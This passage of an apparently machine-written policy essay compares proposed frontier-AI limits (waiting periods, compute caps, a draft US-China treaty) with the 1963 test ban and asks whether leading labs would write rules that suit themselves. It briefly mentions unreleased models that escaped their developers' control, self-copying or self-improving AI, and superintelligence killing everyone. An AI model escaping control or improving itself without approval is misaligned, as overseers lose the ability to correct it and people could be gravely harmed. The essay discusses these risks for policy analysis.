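| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume the rule applies to every new model for years. They suggest a pause in one kind of training matters less than a rule about using AI to build AI. The leaders have a good substitute for six weeks of pretraining, but none as good for their own best models as research assistants.

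### Would leaders write rules that suit themselves?

There is good reason to expect AI limits to restrict only what the leading companies no longer need. These companies know long before a regulator does which methods still matter to them. By the time officials have understood a method, agreed how to measure it and passed a law, the companies may have stopped relying on it. They can then support the law and take credit for it, while competitors that still need the method have to comply. The leading companies also supply many of the experts whom a government would ask for advice, as the weapons laboratories did in 1963.

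In October 2026 the press published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, giving critics an example of a company writing a law for its own industry. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the company's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety. He wrote that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The episode shows that a leader may try to write lenient rules and that others may notice.

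In a letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 15 other organisations urged it to let the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. That would help with conflicts of interest, but the government would still depend on the companies for much of its information.

On the other side, a limit at the frontier has to stop somebody, and the leaders are the only ones there. Amodei's waiting period would apply only to models that were significantly better than earlier ones. Suppose it were 90 days and Chinese companies ignored it. By Raschka's count, the best open Chinese model was 93 days behind the best American ones in early December, so the rule would leave the leaders

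93 − 90 = 3 days

ahead in putting a new model to work on research. With Anthropic's trial period of 14 days they would keep 79. Amodei thinks American companies are usually no more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and if the true figure is near the top of that range they could afford 90 days more easily. The comparison is rough, because Raschka's count covers models on sale and the waiting period covers models that companies use themselves.

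Such a rule is hard to describe as a leader's trick. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He still rejected a pause in a later essay, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He seems willing to give up some of the lead but not all of it. Kennedy took a similar position when he accepted the Joint Chiefs' safeguards.

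The same rule can restrict the leaders most and still preserve their lead. The draft treaty's cap would stop the leaders first, since they are planning the largest training runs. But they could keep using models trained with 10^26 operations, while a country that started later could never train with more than 10^24 and would end up with a worse model. A waiting period instead helps the latecomer, who can use the time to catch up.

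### What China has said

Chinese officials have often complained that a few countries could keep the benefits of AI for themselves. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that in practice meant American restrictions on chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

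These statements sound like Zhou's, but they were about access to chips and technology, not a proposed cap on training, so they are only a rough guide to how China would respond to one. Some leading Chinese scientists have supported limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and others met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They presented this as a limit on all developers, whoever was ahead.

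The draft treaty would give China more than the 1963 treaty did. China would be one of two founding members of the governing council, with a veto over every important decision, and members could normally buy AI chips from each other. That would be considerably better for China than American export controls, which Amodei wants to keep while talking to China about safety. China's models would be only a few months behind when the freeze began, and anyone could keep using open models already published.

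In chipmaking, the treaty would freeze a much larger gap. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The draft treaty bans advances in making AI chips, and the United States could veto sales of the machines that China would need to catch up.

Taiwan's status would also cause difficulty, as it did in 1963. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Beijing has tolerated that arrangement for decades.

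### How far the comparison with 1963 holds

Scher and colleagues use nuclear treaties as models throughout, citing the 1963 treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can check and the 1974 limit of 150 kilotons as one for a numerical cap. The second example is less encouraging than they suggest, because designers tested large warheads at reduced yield to stay under the limit. AI developers likewise train small models to predict how a large one will perform.

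Mauricio Baker studied nuclear inspections in 2023 for lessons about AI. He concluded that governments could reduce the problems of verification to a level they had managed before if they prepared early, and he recommended starting with an incomplete system that was easy to extend. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected this general approach in 2025. They argued that knowledge of how to build capable models was already too widespread, and the cost of building them was falling too quickly, for anyone to stop AI from spreading. They thought governments should concentrate on helping society withstand misuse.

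Several differences support the sceptics. In 1963 any government could measure fallout, but the harm from AI is harder to measure and trace. The public often depends on the company responsible for an accident to disclose it, and ARI complained that companies had not been fully open about unreleased models that escaped their control. The hotline for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing have begun to set up may help, but it will carry only what governments know and choose to report.

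The nuclear powers also had a fairly good idea of what they were giving up, and the Joint Chiefs could list what they could learn only from atmospheric tests. AI developers, by contrast, do not know where the next big improvement will come from. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A leader might give up a method it no longer seems to need, then need it again a year later. Leaders who know this may resist limits that would in fact hold them back very little.

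AI negotiators would also have less time. The nuclear powers argued about a test ban for eight years, during which the main facts about atmospheric testing changed little. A lead of a few months in AI could disappear during the first round of talks, and the leader could lose its reason for accepting or refusing a particular limit. This might help an agreement, since a country that is ahead today can't be sure that a rule favouring the leader will benefit it.

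In 1963 the governments that signed the treaty controlled the bombs, the laboratories and the test sites. Today private companies own most of the models and data centres. A government would have to pass laws to make these companies comply with AI limits, as the United States did after joining the treaties on chemical weapons and the ozone layer. American companies could challenge the AI laws in court and pay for campaigns against them. But a company can also act without waiting for a treaty, as Anthropic did.

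Underground testing, the substitute in 1963, was also harder to detect than the tests the treaty banned, so the difference in detection is one of degree. Even a muffled underground explosion shook the ground, but a small team looking for a better way to train models might need only ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but that finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

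The most important difference between the draft treaty and the 1963 treaty is the effect of countries refusing to join. The 1963 treaty survived although France and China stayed out and tested in the atmosphere. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so a treaty with two determined holdouts would be a failure for their purposes. They therefore propose denying chips to countries that stay out and, if necessary, attacking those countries' data centres. People who think the danger is smaller could accept a treaty much closer to the 1963 one.

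Lifland accepts much of the comparison. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Kennedy did something similar in June 1963 when he promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. But Kennedy could keep testing underground while he waited for an answer. Lifland's pause would stop the research itself, which is why he would end it if talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

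### How to make a limit fairer

A treaty could cover the substitutes from the start, as Scher and colleagues propose, so that the leaders could not switch methods. This would be much more intrusive, because governments would have to monitor researchers as well as machines, and the draft's sponsors concede that an authoritarian government could abuse those powers. The leaders would also be less willing to accept a treaty that restricts them more, as the history of the comprehensive test ban shows.

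Regular reviews could keep a limit from going out of date. The draft requires a conference every three years and lets the head of its technical body change the caps immediately in an emergency, for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could block the change. Three years is a long time between conferences, since training methods could become 27 times as efficient in that period if the research ban failed. A review can also loosen a limit as easily as tighten it, especially if companies have been complaining about lost business since the last one.

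Latecomers might be more willing to accept a limit if they got something in return. The draft offers members chips and access to AI services, much as Kennedy offered France nuclear information. A government today might object, as de Gaulle did, to depending on another country, now for models that run in someone else's data centre. That dependence would be hard to escape, because a country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips. A party to the 1963 treaty can leave after three months and keep its laboratories.

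The most direct remedy would be to make the leaders retire any model that exceeds the cap. Everyone would then start from the same level, and no country could say that the rules protected an old advantage. But OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling those models, so they would fight this harder than almost any limit on future training. An inspector also could not be sure that a company had deleted a model, because a copy of the weights would fit on a few portable drives.
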